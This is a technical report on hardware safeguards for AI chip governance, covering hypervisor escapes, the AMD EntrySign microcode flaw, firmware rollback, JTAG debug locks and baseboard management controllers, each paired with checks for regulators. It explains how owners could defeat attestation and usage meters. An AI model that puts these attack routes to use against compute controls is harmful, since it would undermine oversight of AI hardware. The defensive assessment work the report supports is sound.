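In October 2025 ETH Zurich researchers published RMPocalypse, an attack on the ownership table itself. It exploited the short period during start-up when AMD's security processor sets up the table. The table was not fully protected until the set-up finished, so a hostile hypervisor could write to it. A single eight-byte write was enough to undermine the whole table, and the researchers could then read a guest's secrets and falsify its attestation.

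AMD released firmware updates for the affected processors, but similar problems followed. In February 2026, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published two vulnerability entries on the same day. *CVE-2025-29939* (2026) described a flaw that could let a privileged attacker write to the ownership table during set-up, and *CVE-2025-29948* (2026) described faulty firmware that could let a malicious hypervisor get around the table's protections.

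The two flaws have medium severity scores, 6.9 and 5.9 out of 10. Severity scores are lower when an attack requires high privileges, which makes sense for a cloud customer who partly trusts the provider's administrators. But a server's owner already has those privileges, so an assessor of a governance rule should read the description of each flaw and ignore that reduction in the score.

#### What the hypervisor can do without a flaw

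AMD and Intel treat attacks by a hostile hypervisor as within the scope of their designs, so they patch the flaws that these attacks exploit, unlike the flaws that let physical attacks extract attestation keys. But the owner decides whether to install the patches. The regulator therefore has to refuse reports from machines with old firmware and impose a consequence, such as withholding the owner's next licence.

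A confidential virtual machine also can't reliably preserve its state after it shuts down. If a usage meter saves its total on an encrypted disk, the hypervisor can restart the machine with an earlier copy of the disk. The copy decrypts correctly, and the meter resumes from the lower total. To prevent this, the meter has to compare its total with a counter that the owner can't turn back, held by the regulator or inside a chip.

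The owner can also avoid the meter by running the GPU from another virtual machine, unless the GPU cannot work without the meter. The check for a rule that binds the owner should therefore go on the GPU itself. The confidential virtual machine should support it, for example by summarising a training run without revealing the model.

When the check runs on the GPU, the hypervisor mostly relays messages, but it can still reset the GPU or move it to another guest between jobs. If the count returned to zero after every reset, the owner could avoid the limit without any exploit, so the chip has to save the count in storage that survives a loss of power.

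### Defences and what they leave open

#### Turning off nested virtualisation

Disabling nested virtualisation is the easiest defence for a provider to adopt, since it removes code that most AI customers never use. Training jobs rarely need to run virtual machines inside their own. Many of the providers that Terra's researchers surveyed avoided CVE-2026-99312 because they had never enabled the feature on AMD hosts.

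Two earlier escapes of 2026 also depended on it. Januscape, disclosed in July, had been in the kernel for 16 years. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, a customer with root in one guest could use the flaw to take over the host and every other guest on it. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported Zapscape, a flaw in the code that translates memory addresses for nested guests.

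Some providers can't turn off nested virtualisation, because their customers or their own platforms depend on it. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) describes turning it off as a stopgap that was impossible for some installations, and recommends a corrected kernel instead. Neither PwnEscape nor Vghost depends on nested virtualisation, so turning it off would not have stopped them.

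#### Minimal device support

Each virtual device is host software that processes whatever the guest sends, and a bug in it may let the guest escape its isolation. Removing devices that customers don't need gives the guest fewer opportunities to escape. Vghost's guest attack needed an optional arrangement of devices that a provider could choose not to offer.

Vercel had already taken this approach further than most. Its guests run on Firecracker, a hypervisor program from Amazon that supports only a few devices, and pwn.ai found no misconfiguration. PwnEscape still worked because the guest's packets went through the host kernel's networking code. A guest for AI training also needs GPUs and very fast network links, which limits how much a provider can remove. Giving the guest direct access to these devices bypasses some host software but makes the host's security depend on the IOMMU and the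 devices' firmware.

#### Core slicing

Most clouds run the hypervisor and its guests on the same processor cores, switching between them many times a second. Core slicing, which researchers from Microsoft and other institutions presented in 2023, instead gives each guest whole cores, a fixed portion of memory and its own share of the network and storage devices. The management software runs on different cores, and hardware limits keep each guest inside its slice.

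The guest then has very little hypervisor code to attack. A hostile hypervisor also loses many chances to interfere, because it no longer handles the guest's everyday events or shares a core with the guest, where it could watch the guest's behaviour. The design needs modest changes to the processor, so existing AI servers can't get it through an update. The researchers tested it on a prototype based on RISC-V, an open processor design.

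Slicing has drawbacks for both the provider and the regulator. The provider can't lend a customer's idle cores to somebody else, though this matters less for AI customers who keep their machines busy. And because the management software stays out of the guest, it can record how many GPUs and cores a customer has but very little about what the customer does with them. That is enough to enforce a cap on rented hardware, but a rule about the type of work would need a meter on the GPU.

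#### Formal verification

The best-known formally verified program for this layer is seL4, a small kernel that can also act as a hypervisor. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009. In 2021, researchers at Columbia University applied formal verification to KVM. They moved the functions that protect guests into a core of a few thousand lines and proved that this core keeps each guest's data private and intact, even if an attacker controls the rest of the host's Linux kernel.

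Under that design, an attacker who used a flaw like PwnEscape to take over the host's Linux kernel should still be unable to read other guests' memory. But a usage meter that runs as an ordinary program on the host would be outside the verified core, so the attacker could change it. If a provider wants the proof to protect the rule, the meter must run inside the core or in a separate guest that the core protects, and the specification must include it.

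A proof also rests on assumptions about the hardware. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-52534* (2026) describes a mistake in the microcode of AMD processors that could let a malicious guest write to the host's memory. A verified hypervisor would not prevent this, because its proof assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes. Most such proofs leave out timing, so a guest may still learn secrets from how long shared hardware takes to respond. An assessor should ask for the written specification and its list of assumptions, and check that the provider runs the verified version.

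## Assessing microcode and firmware updates

A proof about a hypervisor relies on assumptions about how the processor behaves. That behaviour depends partly on microcode, which the maker can replace years after selling the chip. Updates let AMD or Intel fix a flaw without recalling processors, but if a processor accepts an update that it should have refused, an attacker can use it to change how the processor behaves.

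### How microcode works

A processor turns a simple instruction, such as adding two numbers, into a single internal operation. A complicated instruction can take more than 50 operations, and microcode specifies their sequence. Makers started to offer microcode updates after it became widely known in 1994 that Intel's Pentium got some divisions wrong. Intel has had an update mechanism since 1995 and AMD since 1999, according to *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019).

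The factory version of the microcode is in read-only memory, so an update goes into a small writable memory inside the processor. That memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the machine has to load the update again at every start. Under Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance*, the motherboard's firmware loads its copy first, and the operating system then loads its own if that is newer. According to *The Linux Microcode Loader* (Yu, Petkov and Raj), Linux also keeps a copy in memory and reapplies it when the processor wakes from sleep. By default, Linux no longer updates microcode on a machine that is already running, partly because an update can remove a feature that a running program is using.

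The server's owner therefore chooses a microcode version every time the machine starts. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* describes it as slightly reassuring that a malicious update disappears when the machine restarts. That helps a company cleaning up after an intruder, but an owner can reload the update automatically. Switching the machine off before an inspection would also remove the evidence from the processor.

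A false update can make an instruction return a wrong answer or skip a check, and every program that uses the instruction will act on the result. Researchers at Google demonstrated this by making an AMD processor's random-number instruction always return 4. They also made it mark the number as invalid, so that correctly written programs would reject it. Software uses random numbers to create secret keys, so an attacker who left out the invalid mark could make the keys guessable.

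Genuine microcode can cause similar trouble by accident. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an earlier attack, CacheWarp, in which one badly implemented instruction let a hypervisor undo recent work inside a confidential virtual machine. A usage meter running there could have lost a total it had just recorded.

### What every update path has to get right

Any updatable component must accept only its maker's code and refuse old versions of that code once someone finds a serious flaw in them.

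Digital signatures are the usual way to verify an update's origin. Intel has signed its microcode since 1995, but AMD's K8 and K10 processors did not check for signatures, and AMD introduced strong protection only in 2011. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) describes an attempt to add the missing check to some of these older chips. The update mechanism is written in microcode, so an update can change the rules for later updates. There was room only for a simple check based on a shared secret key, which is weaker than a public-key signature because anyone who extracts the key can approve updates. An attacker who gets one forged update accepted could also remove a check this way.

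Signatures don't stop anyone from installing an old version, so the chip also needs a minimum version number stored in its fuses. Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* describes this method, which Nvidia calls ratcheting, for its Jetson modules (small computers for robots and similar devices). Software can change a fuse bit from 0 to 1 but never back, so the minimum can only rise.

After a fix is installed, a chip can still load the old version until someone raises the minimum version set in its fuses. Petrie proposes that the factory do this for new AI chips. The regulator can't see the fuses, so Petrie also suggests adding their value to the attestation report if it isn't there already.

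Fuses have several costs:

- The owner can't return to an earlier version after a bad update. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, version 1.6.0 of the firmware for its Hopper server boards could make a GPU drop off its connection to the server during start-up in one confidential mode. Nvidia told customers to use 1.7.0 instead. If a release with a fault like that also raised the minimum, the owner would have to wait for another release.
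- The supply is limited. A counter that uses one bit for each increase and has 32 bits can rise only 32 times. A record of used licences would compete for the same free fuses.
- A mistake in setting the minimum is permanent. If a maker or an attacker raised it above every existing release, the chip would not start until the maker produced a release with a high enough number.

An operator can reduce the first risk by running new firmware for a few weeks before raising the minimum version. The chip still accepts the flawed version during that time, so a regulator should set a deadline for raising the minimum.

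### EntrySign

EntrySign is a flaw in how AMD's processors checked the signature on microcode. It affects every generation from Zen 1 (2017) to Zen 5. To exploit it, an attacker needs kernel-level access on the host, outside any virtual machine. A server's owner already has this access.

#### The property that failed

A processor checks an update's signature against a short fingerprint of the update. This is safe only if nobody can find two different updates with the same fingerprint. Hash functions such as SHA-256 are designed to have this property, called collision resistance.

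AMD calculated the fingerprint with CMAC, a message authentication code, which is not designed to resist someone who knows its secret key. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a mailing-list post relaying Google's findings, reports that the key was an example from a publication by NIST, the American standards agency, and that AMD used it from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4. Google's researchers could therefore get their own microcode accepted as AMD's without AMD's private signing key.

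A better key would probably only have delayed the problem. Every processor needed the same key to calculate the fingerprint, so anyone who extracted it from a single chip could have attacked all the others. In the Google text that Solar Designer quoted, the researchers thought it safe to assume that "such a key will not remain secret forever".

#### What it did to the guarantee

AMD acknowledged that malicious microcode could destroy the confidentiality and integrity of a confidential virtual machine. An owner could have used such microcode to read a model inside the virtual machine, alter a usage meter or falsify a summary of a training run. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) adds that the processor might no longer execute ordinary instructions correctly, so the danger extends beyond confidential computing. However, EntrySign does not let anyone load altered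 firmware onto a GPU, so a licence check there would still work unless it relied on information from the CPU.

AMD had received no reports of attacks on any system when MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) appeared in June 2025. This is weak evidence that owners have not attacked their own servers, because they would have no reason to report it.

#### Dates and fixes

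Google reported the flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent customers a confidential fix on 17 December. In January the motherboard maker ASUS mentioned the fix on a public download page, about two weeks before the agreed disclosure on 3 February 2025. Google published the details and its tools on 5 March. AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors on 7 April, when the fix for Zen 5 servers was due that month but had not yet been released.

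The table gives AMD's release dates for server firmware and the number a verifier should look for in an attestation report. The numbers are specific to each generation, so 23 on one is not weaker than 24 on another.

| Server processors | Generation | Firmware release | Minimum SEV-SNP number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7001 and 7002 | Zen 1 and 2 | 13 December 2024 | None, as these chips lack SEV-SNP |
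| EPYC 7003 (Milan) | Zen 3 | 13 December 2024 | 24 |
| EPYC 9004 (Genoa) | Zen 4 | 16 December 2024 | 23 |
| EPYC 9005 (Turin) | Zen 5 | Planned for April 2025 | AMD listed firmware version 1.55.59 instead |

#### Why the fix needed new motherboard firmware

The faulty check is in the processor's read-only memory, so it returns at every start. AMD's fix replaces it with a check based on a secure hash function, which must be in place before anyone can load malicious microcode. If the operating system installed the fix, an attacker who controlled the operating system could load malicious microcode first. AMD therefore combined the new check with an update to its security processor, which ensures the check is in place before the main processor cores can load microcode updates. Both come in the motherboard's firmware, which each server maker has to release for its own products.

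A machine that keeps its old motherboard firmware also misses later microcode fixes. *EntrySign* (2026), from the Linux distribution Ubuntu, explains that such a machine can't verify AMD's new signature format. Updated kernels can only give it the last compatible microcode, from October 2025.

Some owners have a reason to keep the flaw. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes using unpatched AMD systems to study microcode and run custom versions of it.

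#### Earlier work on Intel

According to Thinkst's *EntrySign*, researchers had earlier bypassed microcode authentication on Intel processors too, in a generation of low-power Atom chips called Goldmont, and learned enough about the microcode to write sophisticated updates of their own. EntrySign was the first easy way to do this on modern high-performance processors. The Atom work therefore doesn't show that Intel's server chips are vulnerable to the same attack, but it does show that "signed since 1995" isn't proof that they are safe.

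### Old firmware on AMD's Milan processors

AMD fixed the EntrySign vulnerability by adding a better check on who wrote an update. AMD's Milan server processors, from 2021, have a separate weakness involving old versions of updates.

In November 2021 AMD disclosed a flaw in how Milan's security processor loads its firmware. The signature covered the encrypted file but not the decrypted code that the processor would run. On Zen 1, the signature had covered the decrypted code. The loader is in read-only memory, so AMD couldn't correct it. Instead, AMD stopped releasing encrypted firmware and raised the version number.

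Shen and Qin found that the chip still accepts the old encrypted releases, because Milan has no fuse-based minimum version for this part of the firmware. They used an old release to run their own code on the security processor. The attack requires administrator control of the server and the ability to rewrite the motherboard's firmware storage, both of which an owner has. It doesn't require physical contact.

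AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls this a legacy attack that has not been possible since a 2021 firmware release. This is true of servers running the newer firmware, but the owner can reinstall the older version. For one related workstation processor, AMD recommends preventing unauthorised changes to the firmware storage, which helps against outsiders but not against an owner who can authorise the changes.

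The higher version number should have limited the damage. AMD ties the key that signs attestation reports to the firmware version, so a server running old firmware can't sign a report for a newer version. These keys are derived from a secret stored in fuses. AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses after start-up, but the factory settings let firmware write to them. Shen and Qin used this oversight to recover the secret, which let them forge reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not released.

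AMD told the researchers that it saw no need for action, because their attack began with a flaw it had already disclosed. That reasoning suits a customer whose cloud provider is honest, but a regulator can't rely on it, because a Milan server's owner could now pass a check for the latest firmware while running different firmware. Rules that depend on such checks should exclude Milan servers. Designers who want to store a version limit or licence record in fuses should specify who can write to the fuses as well as who can read them.

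### Signed firmware on GPUs

Nvidia's GPUs load part of their firmware much as CPUs load microcode. The driver supplies it at every start, so the owner's software determines which version the GPU receives, and the GPU accepts or rejects it.

On GPUs up to the Ampere generation of 2020, a signed program called FWSEC runs after each reset. Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* explains that FWSEC is stored on the card and verifies the firmware of several controllers, including the GSP, before loading it. The signature shows only that Nvidia released the code, not that it is free of flaws. Researchers took over the CMP 170HX through a memory flaw in genuine Ampere start-up code.

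On newer GPUs, the FSP does this job. According to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* in the Linux kernel documentation, the FSP authenticates and starts a first piece of firmware, which then loads the GSP's firmware. This takes fewer steps than the older sequence, which should leave less room for mistakes. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a separate security chip on some H100 boards authenticates the FSP's firmware first, and the FSP's own read-only code then checks it again.

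It is less clear how these GPUs handle old firmware versions. Nvidia documents fuse-based ratcheting for Jetson modules, which it uses because old versions still have valid credentials. The same reason applies here. According to the compatibility matrix for Hopper server boards, customers in confidential mode can't go back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. This could mean that fuses block the older firmware or only that Nvidia doesn't support it. Only a fuse or something equally permanent would stop a determined owner, so an assessor should get Nvidia's answer in writing and test it on a real card.

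Nvidia has published little about how the FSP, GSP and SEC2 work together, so outsiders can't easily rule out a signature-scheme mistake like AMD's. The weak test key that helped attackers on the CMP 170HX is a reason to ask how Nvidia separates test keys from the keys that customers' chips accept.

Flaws in the CPU also matter for GPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia's confidential mode can't operate without the CPU's version of the technology. On an AMD server still vulnerable to EntrySign, an owner could attack the confidential virtual machine that controls the GPU and read the data the two exchange, even if the GPU's own firmware was sound.

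### Defences

#### Sound signatures

A designer should use a standard hash function with a standard public-key signature, and should not store in every chip a secret that can approve updates. The signature must cover exactly the code that will run. On Zen 4 and Zen 5, AMD added a fingerprint of the decrypted firmware to the signed part of the file, which closes the gap in Milan.

Deciding where to put the check is harder. A check in read-only memory is safe from malicious updates, but the maker can't fix flaws in it, as happened with Milan. If updates can replace the check, the maker can repair it, but an attacker who gets past it once may be able to disable it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the permanent part as small as possible and spend most of the review effort on it, because a mistake there would last for the life of the chip.

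#### Independent review

Reviews have repeatedly found flaws in AMD's security processor. Google and AMD found several in a joint audit before the first release of SEV-SNP. AMD published part of the firmware's source code in 2023, and a researcher named Dohrmann then found more, some as basic as typing errors. But reviewers can miss things, and Shen and Qin still found Milan's unprotected fuses in 2026. An assessor should ask for the scope of any audit, including whether it covered the read-only start-up code, the fuse controller and the choice of cryptographic keys. A reviewer who had extracted AMD's microcode key from a processor would have found the worst part of EntrySign in an afternoon by comparing the key with published examples.

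#### Published measurements

Nvidia publishes reference fingerprints for its GPU firmware and driver, and *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* sets out how a verifier compares a GPU's report with them. A match can't show what the firmware does, because outsiders don't have its source code. If Nvidia let an auditor read the source code and rebuild the firmware from it, and the fingerprints matched, a regulator would know that the chip's firmware contained the licence check the auditor had read.

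#### A minimum version

A verifier should refuse any machine whose report shows firmware below a set version. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes a formal process in which Intel releases corrected components, operators install them, and outside parties use attestation to confirm the installation. On AMD's servers, the verifier has to check several version numbers, because the bootloader, SEV firmware and microcode each have their own. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the minimum microcode version for each processor model affected by a 2026 flaw that could corrupt data or divert running programs inside a confidential virtual machine.

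A firmware fix doesn't always change the version number. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announced a fix for a physical attack on the security processor. On Milan processors, the update did not change the bootloader's version number, and a separate status bit shows whether the fix is present. A verifier that compared only version numbers would accept servers without the fix.

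Reports also go out of date. KVM Forum's *Supporting SEV firmware hotload in KVM* (2025) covers ways to update AMD's SEV firmware, or roll it back, while virtual machines are running. A report from the start of a three-month training run may not describe the firmware at the end, so the regulator should ask for new reports at unpredictable times.

The minimum version has to rise often. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 flaws in November 2026, although many were in graphics products and other software that a governance rule might not use. Some fixes were pending or unavailable. A regulator could give owners 30 days to install a fix before refusing their next licence, and less time when attack code is public. If no fix exists, raising the minimum achieves nothing, and the regulator has to decide whether to stop accepting reports from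 that processor until there is one.

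## Assessing debug, repair and management interfaces

Signatures and minimum versions control which firmware a chip loads, but someone with debug access can let the approved firmware load and then change what it does. An assessor therefore has to find every connection that can inspect or alter a chip from outside its normal software, and find out who can open it.

### What a debug interface can do

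The best-known debug interface is JTAG, named after the Joint Test Action Group, which developed it. In its simplest form, it lets a tester set and read the signals at a chip's pins, for example to find a bad solder joint. Makers add their own functions, according to *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022), so JTAG access can allow very different things on different chips. It often lets an engineer halt a processor, read its memory and write new values into it. *System-on-Chip Security Assertions* (2020) says that engineers use JTAG to trace even secure memory when they test a new design, and that it should never be enabled in normal use.

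An owner with full debug access to a GPU could make a failed licence check pass, top up a compute allowance or copy the key that signs the chip's reports.

Makers still can't leave the interface out. Some chips come off the production line with defects, and test equipment has to reach internal circuits to find them. The factory often uses the same access to set the fuses. When a customer returns a failed part, engineers have to look inside it again to learn whether the fault is in that chip or in the design. This analysis is especially valuable for AI chips, which are expensive and fail often.

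### What to lock at each stage of a chip's life

*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) divides a chip's life into testing, packaging, deployment, recall and end of life, and assumes that the company doing the testing may be untrustworthy. The table adapts those stages to an AI chip that needs a licence. The entries are recommendations and do not describe any maker's current practice.

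| Stage | What should be open | Who can open more | What a regulator should confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory test | Test access, while the chip holds no final keys | The maker, with a secret code | The maker has accounted for every working chip |
| Assembly into a server | Tests of the pins and connections | The maker | The chip's identity is on the register, and the maker locked the security processor before loading its keys |
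| In use | Health readings such as temperature | The maker, for one named chip at a time | The chip's signed report shows that it is in its production state |
| Return for repair | General circuits, once the chip's secrets are out of reach | The maker, after telling the regulator | The chip's licences are cancelled |
| Disposal | Nothing | Nobody | The keys are gone and the chip is off the register |

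Fuses should make these moves one-way, so that a chip in use can never go back to factory test. Someone may have altered a repaired chip while it was open, so the safest policy is to give the customer a different one. If the maker returns the original, the chip should have a new identity so that the regulator treats it as new.

OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root of trust, has life-cycle states of this kind. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend it as one option for FlexHEG's guarantee processor. A blank OpenTitan chip needs secret tokens to enter its test state, in which JTAG is always on. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes a research prototype that its designers built to stay in this state, because going through the proper stages was difficult and their research didn't require it. A commercial chip left in the same state would have no debug protection.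 An assessor should therefore read the design documents and also check the state of finished chips bought at random.

### Permanent locks, passwords and signed permission

The simplest lock is a fuse meant to turn debugging off permanently. It leaves no password or signing key to steal, but the maker loses its best tool for studying returned parts. It may also be possible to turn debugging back on despite the fuse.

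Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a small, cheap microcontroller, has a one-time setting that disables debugging. The chip stores eight copies of the setting and disables debugging if at least three are set, so corrupting one or two copies doesn't re-enable it. However, a temporary register can override the setting while the chip is running. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) reports that researchers used a laser to re-enable debugging of the chip's secure functions. The register has a lock, but the chip's documentation describes it as protection against accidental writes by software. The attack needs laboratory equipment and physical access to each chip, so it would be slow to repeat across a fleet. A designer can avoid the weakness by connecting the one-time setting to the debug port with nothing in between that can override it.

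Protecting an interface with a password keeps repair possible. *Self-HWDebug* (2024), a study of using language models to fix hardware flaws, uses a password check as its example of a secure JTAG interface. A password may be enough to stop a passing thief, but an owner could record it during an authorised repair on the premises and reuse it. If every chip has the same password, one recording unlocks them all. The password check can also contain mistakes. The organisers of a 2018 hacking contest, described in *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018), added password locks to the JTAG interfaces of two chip designs and planted bugs in the designs for teams to find. They required the locks to withstand an attacker with physical access, and a regulator should require the same.

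Signed permission is the best choice for a chip in use. The chip produces a fresh random number, and the repair engineer sends it to the maker with the chip's identity. If the maker approves, it signs a permission that specifies the chip, the random number and the level of access. The chip checks the signature and opens only that level. As in attestation, the fresh number stops anyone from reusing an old permission. As with a licence, the chip holds no secret that would help forge a new one.

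The maker's signing key then becomes part of the trusted computing base. A thief, a bribed employee or a government that can compel the maker could use it to unlock any chip. Under a treaty, a rival state might reasonably see this as a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring several parties to approve changes to FlexHEG's rules, and the same requirement could apply to unlocking a chip.

Signed permission also fails on a chip that is too badly damaged to check a signature. A maker may want a simpler way to access those chips, and an attacker would look for it first. A sensible compromise is to lock the security processor permanently and allow signed access to everything else. The maker could not then diagnose some faults in the security processor, but could still investigate most of the chip.

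### Intel's management engine

Intel's management engine is a separate processor built into the company's computer platforms. It is a useful precedent because, as Petrie and Aarne note, Intel has used it for anti-theft features and for licensing a processor's capabilities.

In 2017 Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy found a memory-handling mistake in the engine's signed firmware that let them run their own code on the engine and then open its debug interface through a USB port. They needed to rewrite part of the motherboard's firmware storage, which usually requires physical access. Intel released corrected firmware, but on the affected generation an owner who could rewrite that storage could also reinstall the old version. Debug access to a low-power Atom chip later helped researchers extract Intel's microcode, which made the Goldmont work possible.

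A second flaw, disclosed in November 2021, was in the debug logic itself. Some of Intel's Pentium, Celeron and Atom processors let a person with physical access turn on debugging functions that should have stayed off, and researchers warned that an attacker could extract secret keys. Computer makers distributed the fix as a firmware update.

In the first case, the debug lock worked as designed until a software flaw let the researchers take over the code that controls it. An assessor should therefore find out which firmware can open the debug interface, and treat any flaw in that firmware as a weakness in the lock.

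### Debug modes that need no probe

AMD and Intel allow a confidential virtual machine to start with debugging permitted, so that developers can investigate crashes. The hypervisor can then read and change the machine's memory with the processor's help. This is a documented feature, so there is no flaw to patch.

Suppose an owner starts a regulator's approved usage meter with debugging enabled. The attestation report would correctly show the approved software and current firmware, and it would be signed with a genuine key. The owner could still lower the meter's total or copy any key it held. The only warning would be the debug setting, which AMD and Intel include in the signed report, so the verifier has to refuse any machine that permits debugging. The owner can't pass this check and switch debugging on afterwards, because the setting can't change while the machine is running.

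The verifier should also check whether hardware or software signed the report. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains that either dedicated hardware or a software-based security module signs it, depending on the technology. If a rule is meant to bind the owner, the verifier should require the hardware's signature, because an owner might be able to change a software module to falsely report that debugging is off.

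Nvidia's confidential mode has a developer version called CC-DevTools. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that this version keeps encryption on but opens the GPU's performance counters. The full mode closes them because they could reveal how a customer's program behaves. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* warns that the developer mode can make a GPU's measurements differ from the published reference values. An unsupported driver can cause the same mismatch, and the verifier should refuse the GPU in either case.

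Some of those GPUs will belong to honest operators. In the Nvidia forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a user pointed out that Nvidia's deployment guide used developer mode as its example. Gu and colleagues found that the mode setting can be stored in memory attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset, so an operator could select developer mode for a test and forget to change it back. A regulator could allow a few days to correct the setting, but should not count work done in the meantime as verified.

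Nertney and Mandakolathur also state that JTAG is disabled when the GPU is in confidential mode. But a licence check has to work in ordinary mode too, since the owner chooses the mode. An assessor should ask Nvidia to confirm in writing that JTAG is locked in every mode on the chips it sells.

Ordinary mode also leaves much more open to software than confidential mode does. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million addresses that a server can use to reach an H100's control registers. In ordinary mode, where the server's administrators can also change the registers, 7.94% of the addresses returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, or 1,042 addresses. Nvidia has not published what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them would affect a rule. The half-speed limit on gaming cards depended on settings that the kernel could change, so Nvidia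 should identify every writable register that a licence check or meter relies on.

### Performance counters as meters

Some proposals for compute metering would use counters that Nvidia designed to help developers find slow parts of their programs. Developers usually want to choose which events a counter records and to reset it before each test. An owner could use the same controls to hide work from a meter.

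Confidential mode gives a verifier the best evidence of what firmware a GPU is running, but it also stops outside tools from reading the counters. A meter would need its own protected connection to the counters that stays open in every mode and that the owner can't reset. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate, and a separate guarantee processor where rules need stronger assurance. This is sensible as long as the regulator treats the counter figures as the provider's own records rather than as proof.

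### The board management controller

Most servers contain a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor, memory, operating system and network connection, and it works even when the main server is switched off. Data centres use BMCs to manage thousands of machines without sending a technician to each one. According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), one BMC login gives access to the server's keyboard and screen, power switch, start-up disk and firmware updates.

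A server's owner already has the login for its baseboard management controller (BMC). Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a BMC can normally reach GPU firmware updates and performance counters, among other things. They add that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block the BMC from customer data and let it read only anonymous data on the card's health. The GPU also still checks Nvidia's signature on any firmware the BMC delivers, which matters more for a licence check.

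#### A flaw that led to the GPU board

On Nvidia's eight-GPU Hopper boards, a dedicated HGX Management Controller (HMC) manages the GPUs and their firmware updates. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* describes a flaw that let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the HMC. The attacker might then run code there or tamper with data. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Hopper HGX 8-GPU* classifies the cause as an internal asset exposed at an unsafe debug level. Nvidia fixed the flaw with a software update, as heise's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reported. In September 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* described a flaw in Nvidia's newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems in almost identical words.

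An attacker who controls the HMC can't forge GPU firmware, but could probably hold back an update, install an old signed version if the GPU still accepts it, or give a false list of installed versions. A regulator should therefore get version numbers from the GPU's own signed report and ignore the management controller's list.

Management software can also be part of the GPU's firmware. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016* (2025) covers a flaw in a management controller on servers with AMD's MI300X GPUs, and the fix was a GPU firmware update. Any minimum version set for GPU firmware should take such flaws into account.

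#### Outsiders and persistent infections

Exploiting the HMC flaw required administrator access to the BMC, which outsiders can often get. The Hacker News (2025) reported in March that a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used BMC program, let attackers bypass the login and tamper with firmware. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10. In June 2025, according to Moore, it became the first BMC flaw on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited.

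Moore's 2026 research used AI models to help examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, and confirmed 123 flaws. Most require a valid login to exploit, but four combinations of flaws gave administrator access without one. In a sample of about 130,000 management devices on corporate networks, including the new flaws raised the share that an attacker could easily take over without a login from 8.3% to 29.2%. TechSpot listed Nvidia systems based on OpenBMC, an open-source BMC program, among the affected products. The sample was not limited to AI servers, so the rate in AI data centres may be quite different.

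Malware on a BMC can also survive a clean-up, because reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't touch the BMC's storage. iLOBleed, malware found on Hewlett Packard Enterprise controllers in 2021, faked a firmware upgrade and stayed in place. Signature checks have also been unreliable. The firmware security company Binarly (2026) bypassed Supermicro's fixes for two earlier flaws in its BMC firmware check, and Supermicro released more patches in January. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026) also reports that a controller with the latest firmware still accepted an older version.

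These problems affect Petrie and Aarne's suggestion that a replaceable server-management module could serve as a guarantee processor. The module is easy to swap and can already read the board's power use. However, it is off the main data path, and they warn that an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. A baseboard management controller (BMC) can provide supporting evidence, such as power figures to compare with a usage report, but it should not decide whether a GPU may run.

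A cloud provider that enforces rules on its customers should keep BMCs on a separate network, prevent customers from reaching them through the server, and have its own staff test the BMCs by attacking them. The cloud company CoreWeave does this kind of testing, and Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits CoreWeave's team with finding a flaw that could permanently compromise a BMC.

### Checks on debug access

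#### Erasing secrets before unlocking

The chip should destroy or permanently block access to its signing key, its licences and any customer data before the debug interface opens. If the owner then cuts the power partway through, the chip is left locked and without its secrets, whereas a chip that unlocks first might still have them. If the key is in fuses, the design must either overwrite it by setting its remaining bits or block every route for reading it. An assessor can test this by asking the maker to unlock a sample chip and then trying to produce a valid report under the chip's old identity.

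#### Reporting the debug state

An attestation report should state the chip's life-cycle stage, whether any debug access is open, and how many times it has been unlocked. The count is necessary because an owner could open the interface and close it again before asking for a report. The count has to be kept in fuses or other storage that debugging can't change.

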